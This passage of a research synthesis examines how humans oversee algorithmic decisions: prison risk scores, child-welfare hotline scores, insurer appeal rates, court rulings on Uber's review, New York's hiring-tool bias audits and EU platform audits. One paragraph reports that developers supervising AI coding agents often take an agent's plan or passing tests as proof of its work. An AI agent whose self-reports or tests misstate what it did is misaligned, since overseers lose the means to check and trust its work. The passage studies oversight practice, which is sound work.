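A more favourable explanation for the agreement is that officials have little reason to override RisCanvi. Castillo Ocaranza, one of the two researchers, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If the experts can't predict reoffending any better, frequent overrides would add little except harsher ratings. Officials may also depart from the tool when they make the final decision, which comes after the risk level is validated and isn't covered by the 95 percent. Camps said that a prisoner with a high rating can still go out and one with a low rating can be kept in.

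### A hotline with better records

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often did not follow miscalculated scores. The hotline recorded each displayed score and each decision. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) used 28,736 of these records to compare workers with different amounts of experience.

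Among senior workers, who had done the job before the tool was introduced, the chance of sending a report for investigation rose by 0.8 percentage points with each extra point on the tool's 20-point scale. Among junior workers, the regular staff hired later, it rose by 1.1 percentage points. These estimates adjust for the type of allegation, the family and the supervisor. From the lowest score to the highest, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior workers and 21 for junior workers. Senior workers also sent more reports for investigation at any given score.

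Cheng and Chouldechova stress that they measured patterns in decisions, not their quality, and they had no reliable data on which children came to harm. The junior workers may have made better use of the tool, or they may have come to depend on it because they learned the job with it. An agency might worry that, in the second case, it would lose independent judgement as older staff left. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap between the two groups.

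Experience made no detectable difference to how staff coped with the software fault, but the direction of the error made a large difference. When the displayed score was too low, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to send the report for investigation than when the same score was correct. When it was too high, they were about 4 percentage points less likely to do so. Reviewers at this hotline therefore did much more to correct missed danger than to protect families from inflated scores. Inflated scores may be harder to spot, or staff may have preferred an unnecessary visit to a missed case of abuse.

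The county also made investigation "mandatory" when the tool's score for the risk of foster care was 18 or more, unless a supervisor overrode the requirement. In the 1,494 such cases for which both the displayed and the corrected score survive, staff investigated only 63 percent. This could mean that staff ignored the rule or that supervisors used the discretion it gave them. Either way, neither the county's written policy nor the assumption that people nearly always defer to a score describes well what happened.

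### What teams say when they see a score

Recordings of meetings can show whether a team that agreed with the software had already made up its mind, which a log does not record. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where child-protection teams discussed 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The county was running its own randomised trial of a risk score, so only some of the teams could see one.

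The teams with access had instructions to discuss the case first, then look up the score and take it into account. Their three-hour training had explained that the score left out everything in the new report and that no score required a particular decision. Some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

When a very high or very low score matched a team's view, the team noted the agreement and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its view. Teams paid little attention to scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found such scores useless. The screen also showed the share of children at each score who later went into care, which would have helped the teams interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score itself.

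Teams had their longest discussions when a score contradicted their judgment, but they mostly discussed what was wrong with the score. Caseworkers argued that it gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it didn't account for context. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Only two decisions changed after a team saw the score. In both, the team had planned to take no further action but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16 or 20.

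These teams usually reached a view before they looked at the score, so a decision that matched the score was often a separate judgement that happened to agree with it. In an override log, that agreement would look the same as deference to the score.

Whether the teams were right to discount the scores is less clear. They had information that the tool lacked, such as whether the parent named in the old records still lived with the child. But they examined only the scores they disagreed with, and some of their explanations were wrong. Several assumed that the score reflected parents' criminal records, which it did not include. A team that accepts every score it agrees with and explains away the rest will use the tool mostly to confirm its judgments and rarely to correct them.

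Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between the scores and the final decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval includes an increase of nearly 80 percent in the odds of investigation for a score ten points higher. The meetings were recorded soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings, so later or unrecorded meetings may have gone differently.

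Interviews cost less than recordings but rely on what people say about themselves. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about three decision tools. Nine described combining the tool with their own judgement and five described ignoring it, with some people in both groups. Only one seemed to defer to it. She had said that the number of warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow then asked her about a hypothetical child she had met and had no worries about, but for whom the tool showed five flags, and she said she would investigate at once.

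Snow suspects that caution explains this more than deference does, since nobody in the study was willing to drop a case because of a low score. Still, the contradiction shows that people's general descriptions of their own habits are weak evidence of what they do. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool and could only say what they expected to do. Few professionals are likely to tell an interviewer that they do whatever the computer suggests, so deference may be more common than it appears from these interviews.

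Oversight also differs from the ideal in work that doesn't involve decisions about people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, who supervise AI agents that write and change software. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent at work. To save time in the final review, some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Many had split the work into small pieces that were easy to check afterwards, so their lack of monitoring was not necessarily careless. One developer read and approved every line. Auditors would miss most of this oversight if they looked only for live supervision, and they wouldn't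 detect the shortcuts by counting approvals.

### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

Appeal outcomes cover only the decisions that someone appeals, which limits what they show about errors. They might otherwise seem a better guide than overrides, because an appeal brings in a second reviewer and often new evidence.

In Poland, the law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's profile or demand that a person reconsider it, though many complained through administrative law. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut large numbers of people out of employment programmes without giving them an appeal. In Catalonia, according to AlgorithmWatch, judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker, which makes it very hard for prisoners to appeal the algorithm's output. The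 count of successful appeals against either system would therefore be low or zero, however many people it had misjudged.

Singh and Castillo propose a substitute for an appeal when prisoners can't contest a score. They built 78 models of about equal accuracy and would give each prisoner the lowest score from any of them. They call this a built-in appeal because the prisoner would automatically get the benefit of any reasonable doubt between models. However, the method would not be more lenient than RisCanvi, the current system. In their test, it wrongly flagged 28 percent of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 5 percent for RisCanvi, because the new models correctly flag far more of those who do.

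The success rate of appeals covers only the decisions people appealed, so a high rate can be misread as the error rate for all decisions. Suppose an insurer uses software to help decide which treatments to pay for and refuses 10,000 requests. Patients appeal 500 of the refusals and win 400 times, a reversal rate of 80 percent. Nobody has checked the other 9,500 refusals, so the error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 4 percent, if the unchecked refusals were all right, to 99 percent, if they were all wrong.

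A random check of the unappealed refusals would show the overall error rate. If 10 percent of them were wrong, that would add 950 errors to the 400 already known, for an error rate of 13.5 percent. Of the 1,350 patients wrongly refused, 950, or 70 percent, would never have had the error corrected.

Even the 400 may not all be errors. If half of those patients won because their doctor sent in a missing test result, the insurer was right to refuse them on the papers it had, and the error rate falls to 11.5 percent. But an appeal reviewer may also uphold a bad refusal.

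Official American figures show much the same pattern. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a part of the US public health insurance system mainly for people over 65. In 2023 they refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to an analysis of federal data by the health research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those. The insurers therefore reversed just under 10 percent of all refusals on appeal.

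The US health department's inspector general checked a sample of refusals from June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Its 2022 report found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The appeal figures come from different years, but the comparison shows that more than 80 percent of appealed refusals can be reversed even when a far smaller share of all refusals is wrong. Neither set of figures separates refusals that involved an algorithm from those that did not.

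Claims about particular algorithms come mostly from lawsuits. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over nH Predict. This software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The estates allege that UnitedHealth used the software's estimates to overrule patients' doctors. They also allege that the software has a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal.

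By the plaintiffs' own numbers, proven errors make up less than 0.2 percent of refusals, but the true rate could be almost anything above that. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead and dismissed others, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

An insurer can fairly reply to such figures that people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal, and that many win with documents the insurer had not seen. The plaintiffs' suspicion is also reasonable, because when very few people appeal, an insurer can reverse nearly every contested refusal and still save money on the rest.

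### What judges accepted as human involvement

Courts seldom measure how well reviewers perform, but they can require a company to prove that a review took place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so in April 2023, in cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. If the decisions were solely automated, Article 22 of the GDPR applied, and the drivers could demand an explanation of the logic behind them. Uber replied that specialist staff had investigated each case and that two of them had to agree before anyone lost an account. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. The appeal court did not, and it concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Two gaps in the evidence counted against the company:

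- Staff had decided the cases remotely, at an office in Kraków, without giving the drivers a chance to be heard.
- Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those staff had.

The court was asking about what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Two signatures proved that people could stop a deactivation, but not that they knew enough to decide whether to. The drivers might have been able to explain an odd-looking trip, as the woman with the duplicate payslip could explain it.

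The Ola case, decided on the same day, mostly concerned what the company had to tell drivers about its automated systems, including their fraud scores. The lower court had found in 2021 that no human took part when Ola's system deducted money from drivers' pay for rides it classed as invalid, so the judges had no human review to assess.

The Uber ruling is strong evidence that a two-person rule can fail to satisfy a court, but weaker evidence of what happened in Kraków. The judges decided that Uber had not proved meaningful review, but they did not find that its staff never opened the files. The staff may have investigated competently while Uber kept poor records or preferred not to reveal how it detects fraud. Drivers with weaker complaints may also never have sued, so a few litigated cases can't show how often Uber's review failed.

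Later in 2023, the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment shifted the focus from the reviewer's credentials to the reviewer's influence, because the court examined how strongly a lender draws on a score. An override log is relevant to that test, though it was not to the one in the Uber case. If the Uber employees had rejected a good share of the software's fraud alerts, that would suggest they had real influence.

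Courts can rule against a system for reasons unrelated to its human reviewers. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling of unemployed people. It accepted the objection that parliament, not the government, should have defined what data the tool could use. Clerks almost never overrode the tool, but that was not a basis for the finding. The government then decided to abolish the profiling.

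## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain independent bias audits of their hiring tools since July 2023. One group of researchers searched for the published audits the way a job applicant would, and another analysed every audit it could find. State auditors then examined the city agency that enforces the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

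### Searching as a job applicant would

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for an audit report and for the notice that tells applicants about the tool. They recorded anything that might qualify, and the researchers removed what did not. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

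The search and follow-up emails turned up audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Only 11 employers had published both. The rate for audits was only slightly higher among the 267 employers that had a New York job open at the time, 14 of which had posted one.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude that 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can therefore use the same software, yet only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to tell anyone.

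Outsiders can count the employers that comply with the law, but they can't tell which of the others are breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, posted the audit where few people would look, or received an unflattering audit and kept it private.

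The email replies suggest that many employers thought they were exempt. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, though nobody checked these claims and the other employers may have had different reasons. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), an accountants' society's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, cites an auditor of hiring tools who said many employers consider themselves exempt because their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". Under DCWP's rules, that alone does not exempt them, since a tool that outweighs every other factor is covered even if a person makes the final choice. In practice, an employer can cite its human reviewers as a reason to skip an audit without showing that they ever reject the tool's ranking. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive to cite human review.

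Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A federal discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with bad results could serve as evidence in one. Some auditors told another research team, Groves and colleagues, that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with unfavourable results. The employer did not reply to their questions and may have stopped using the tool.

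Even where employers had published something, applicants would have struggled to find it. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. They were told to record any document that could plausibly be an audit, and fewer than a third of those they recorded were audits. A real applicant would face the same mixture of privacy notices, diversity statements and financial reports.

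### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool passes 100 of 200 white applicants (50 percent) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45 percent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. If the tool had passed only 38 of the Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.76, which is below the threshold. This threshold is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination.

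*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. There are more audits than reports because a report can cover several tools or jobs. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. The team spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies. An industry report says that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law doesn't cover all such software, so the gap is another case of null compliance and doesn't prove that companies broke the law.

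In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3 percent, were below 0.8. The first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios, so the results are closer than they look. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about half of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one that was.

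An impact ratio alone can't distinguish a real disparity from chance, so the 53 percent is not the share of tools that discriminate. Audits must cover sex, race and every combination of the two, so some groups are very small. If a tool passes five of a group's ten applicants, one more rejection lowers the group's selection rate from 50 to 40 percent, enough to move its ratio from 1.0 to 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. Among the cases with a low ratio by race, or by race and sex together, 41 percent involved a non-white group selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest followed no clear pattern.

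Auditors did not always calculate the ratio as the law defines it, either. The law compares each group with the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1 because the auditor had used another group for comparison. This can hide a disparity. If a third group in the example had a selection rate of 60 percent, the correct ratio for Black applicants would be 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, but an auditor who still compared them with white applicants would report 0.90. DCI Consulting Group conducted most of the audits with this problem, and its method of combining results sometimes produced a different comparison group.

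### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants leave questions about race and sex blank. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor lacked this information for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to state how many applicants they left out for this reason, but not to estimate how much including them could change the results.

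Gerchick and colleagues did this by calculating the lowest and highest rates that the missing information would allow. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown race. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if all x belong to it and the tool selected every one of them. Therefore:

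s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both limits by the rate of the most selected group gives limits for the impact ratio. The calculation holds the other groups' rates constant.

In the example, suppose another 30 applicants did not state their race. A third of the applicants who did were Black, so a milder assumption is that a third of the 30, or ten people, are Black.

| Assumption | Lowest rate for Black applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest rate | Highest ratio |
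|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 are Black | 45 / 130 = 34.6% | 0.69 | 75 / 130 = 57.7% | 1.15 |
| 10 of the 30 are Black | 45 / 110 = 40.9% | 0.82 | 55 / 110 = 50.0% | 1.00 |

Under the first assumption, the true ratio could be well below 0.8, even though the published ratio is 0.90. Among real audits that disclosed how many applicants' backgrounds were unknown, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28 percent could be if they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants.

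The calculation shows that many of the published ratios are too uncertain to show that a tool passes the four-fifths rule. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools fail it. The first assumption can't be true of every group at once, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. The second is milder, but the lower limit still assumes that the tool rejected every unknown member of the group. People who skip the question may also differ from those who answer it.

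Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because employers know how many of the unknown applicants passed. If 12 of the 30 passed, at most 18 rejected applicants could be added to the Black group. The lowest possible ratio would then be (45 / 118) / 0.50, or about 0.76 instead of 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish this pass rate, which the law does not require.

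Such a calculation helps little for the smallest groups. An audit may include only a handful of American Indian or Native Hawaiian applicants, so a few applicants of unknown race could change their ratio to almost any value. The law also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

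### Data that may not describe the employer's tool

Of the 44 reports, three-quarters used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16 percent, about seven reports, used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. The researchers couldn't identify the source in the other 9 percent. Some of the test data had no apparent connection to how the tool treats people. In at least one case, a random number generator assigned scores to invented applicants. Random scores are roughly equal across groups however the tool treats real applicants, so they almost guarantee a ratio near 1. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Because so few reports used test data, most of the law's problems have other causes.

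Historical data can also mislead, because an auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can then publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all about tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling is legal and gives larger samples, but readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

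Employers also use the same tool in different ways, and the required figures don't reflect this. When a tool gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group scored above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each are above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, 7 percent of men and 3 percent of women get interviews. The ratio is then 0.43, which the audit would not show.

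Basic facts were also often missing. In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. In 62 percent, they could not tell which job the tool was for. Some auditors still drew confident conclusions. One firm declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

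Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small share of these problems to employers or auditors breaking the rules. Local Law 144 allows pooled data, median scores and missing demographic data. In auditing terms, the design of the safeguard is weak, so an employer that complies fully may still publish a figure that is of little use for detecting discrimination.

### How the agency enforced the law

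In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the state auditors tested whether complaints would reach the agency. They made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. The method resembles a test with planted errors, since the auditors knew what should happen to each call. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that in one call the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

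The state auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The agency had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these, but if all of them are real, the agency caught at most one in 17. DCWP had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted experts in the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it used neither.

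DCWP had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the ACLU, which included only companies that had published an audit. A company that used a covered tool but published no audit therefore had almost no chance of attracting the agency's attention unless someone complained.

It is unclear how far DCWP could have enforced the law proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state auditors concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely attempted it, and DCWP blamed limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt.

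The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking of cases and closer work with the technology office. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and it said it might look at only some of the potential violations the auditors had identified.

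The agency's main defence was that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This defence is weak because an agency that waits for complaints, most of which may never reach it, would see little evidence whether or not employers were complying. Applicants also seldom complain, because they rarely know that a tool assessed them, let alone whether the law covers it.

DCWP has since become more assertive in general. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His first priorities in January 2026 were hidden fees and subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In February DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and notices to more than 270 of them. The inspections let it look for violations without waiting for complaints,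 but the campaign targeted exploitative agencies, not hiring software.

The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The following month, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at DCWP, and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. More staff could help DCWP keep its promises to the Comptroller. The best way to test whether it has would be for the state auditors to repeat their calls and their review of the 32 companies.

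### Four failures and their remedies

The studies describe four different failures, and the remedies that researchers and auditors propose address them separately.

| Failure | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope: the law covers only tools with a dominant role, and audits consider only race and sex | Cover any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking (Wright and colleagues); add groups defined by age, disability and other characteristics (Gerchick and colleagues) |
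| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Require employers to register an audit with the agency before they use a covered tool (Gerchick and colleagues) |
| Weak data | Report the effect of missing demographics, and ratios across the whole range of scores (Gerchick and colleagues) |
| Complaint-led enforcement | Search for violations using research and leads from other agencies (the Comptroller) |

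Fixing one failure would leave the others in place. Strict enforcement would produce more audits, but DCWP could not penalise an employer for lawfully pooling other companies' data. Better data would not help anyone assess employers that publish no audit. A broader definition of covered tools would leave employers less room for interpretation, but someone would still have to check that they applied it honestly.

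Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. On its own, this could make matters worse, because an employer with a ratio of 0.7 would have even more reason to claim that its tool was exempt. It would work better alongside compulsory registration. Employers might also be more willing to publish their audits if the law barred their use against them in court, though this could harm applicants with a valid claim.

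### What the law made public

Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Because of it, researchers now have selection rates for tools from more than 20 vendors, including many unfavourable figures that employers published despite the legal risk. Gerchick and colleagues combined all the results in an open dataset that lets others compare tools, auditors and years. Without the published reports, nobody outside the companies would have known that an auditor had used random numbers, and DCWP would have had no list of 32 companies to review.

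This record is easily lost. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 counterpart for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, though some employers without one may have stopped using their tools. Other employers posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results for anyone who had not saved a copy. The researchers saved copies and recommend that the enforcing agency run a public archive.

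The law has also changed what some employers do. One told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had given up the tools, even without enforcement. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to matter in this way. To comply, an employer has to measure what its tool does and discuss whether it needs the tool.

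Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces the tool. Human recruiters can discriminate too, and the law does not require anyone to calculate their impact ratios. An applicant who finds an audit with a ratio of 0.85 therefore can't tell whether a human recruiter would be fairer, and neither can an employer deciding whether to drop its software.

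## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, Booking.com and Wikipedia. These services use software to rank posts, select advertisements, remove content and help decide whose account to suspend. The European Commission publishes a list of the services that must be audited, whereas under Local Law 144 each employer decides whether it needs an audit.

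The platform chooses and pays the auditor, who rates compliance with each obligation separately. One negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. Where a rating is less than positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to write an implementation report, in which it explains how it will carry out each recommendation or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The auditor cannot penalise anyone, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

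### Five ways to gather evidence

Most of the auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims about anything other than past financial results. It requires the auditor to collect enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes the five techniques the standard offers. An auditor could use each of them to test, for example, a platform's claim that it promptly tells people who report illegal content what it has decided.

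| Technique | What the auditor does | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, settings or code | Reads the written procedure and a sample of the messages sent |
| Observation | Watches someone else carry out the process | Sits beside a moderator who is handling a report |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the process | Interviews the head of moderation |
| Confirmation | Asks a third party for evidence | Asks people who filed reports whether they got an answer |
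| Re-performance | Carries out the process independently | Files a report and times the reply |

Accountants developed these techniques for ledgers and approval procedures, which usually work the same way from day to day. Solarova and colleagues argue that the techniques are poorly suited to recommendation software because it keeps learning from its users and may behave differently a week after the audit.

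The techniques also provide little evidence if auditors use them sparingly. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* quotes the audit firm EY, which "inspected a submission" to Facebook's reporting system and found that a receipt arrived without undue delay. EY's audit report does not explain whether the firm tried different devices, types of content or kinds of user. Under an earlier German law on illegal content, testers sent platforms large numbers of reports and measured the response, much as New York's state auditors did with their calls to the city helpline.

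### The first two rounds

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) provides the fullest count of the results, covering every report published by December 2025. KPMG has an interest in showing that the audits work, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

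| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines audited | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive or positive with comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

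The overall opinions are not very informative, because a single negative rating is enough for a platform to fail. If auditors rate 6 percent of a platform's 75 obligations negative, it gets four or five negative ratings. The ratings of single obligations are more useful, but they also depend on how auditors count. Wikipedia went from no negative ratings in the first round to the highest share of any platform in the second. But its auditor rated whole articles of the act, and KPMG counted each rating once for every obligation in the article.

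KPMG describes the results as a steady improvement. The percentages for individual obligations leave out those on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so a negative rating can disappear from the total without the platform fixing anything, as happened at X. The second round also included four new platforms.

The share of negative ratings rose from 15 to 43 percent for the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. Negative ratings on recommendation systems fell to zero. The duty to assess risks to society, such as risks to elections and public health, drew many comments but few negative ratings. KPMG found that platforms' procedures for assessing these risks had matured. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the coverage of elections and public debate in the two rounds of risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution". Both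 findings can be right, since a platform can document its process better without understanding the risks any better.

The Act bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means. In the second round, auditors rated 90 percent of platforms positive on this duty and the rest positive with comments. Such a rating can rest on little evidence. X's first auditor established that human agents decide appeals and that colleagues check the decisions the agents overturn, but it did not report how often the agents were right. KPMG notes that some platforms' public reports also lack error rates for their automated moderation.

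The third round is under way. Some reports had not yet appeared on 1 December, so nobody can yet count the auditors' opinions (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The audits should also cover a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Later rounds will include ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit, which the Commission added to its list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

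### No opinion where the Commission is investigating

In the first round, EY formally stated that it reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. These statements, called disclaimers of opinion, covered some of the most important duties, including risk assessment and the protection of children. In each case the Commission had opened an investigation.

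EY reasoned that the Commission might hold significant evidence against Facebook that EY had not seen, so EY could not be sure it had enough evidence for an opinion. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong, recommends this approach in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms are also worried about liability, since an auditor would be in an awkward position if it declared a platform compliant and the Commission then fined the platform.

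Holznagel argues that the act does not allow auditors to skip an obligation for this reason, and goes through the defences they might have raised:

- Sensitive information could justify blacking out parts of the public report, but the auditor would still have to do the work.
- A platform's refusal to cooperate might be an excuse, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.
- Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves, and the auditors did not invoke it.

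The duty to explain a missing conclusion partly supports the auditors, since it implies that some conclusions will be missing. But it doesn't establish that an open investigation is a good enough reason to omit one. Auditors never see all the evidence that others hold, and they could report what they found and add that the Commission may know more.

As a result, outside scrutiny stops where there is most reason for suspicion, and investigations can last for years. KPMG gave no conclusion in 2024 on whether TikTok protected children adequately. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to do so, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). KPMG also gave no conclusion on how AliExpress, the online marketplace, managed its risks. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

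### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened an investigation into X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, still gave opinions on the obligations under investigation. FTI does not follow the European Contact Group's guidance, and it used standards for auditing information systems instead of ISAE 3000.

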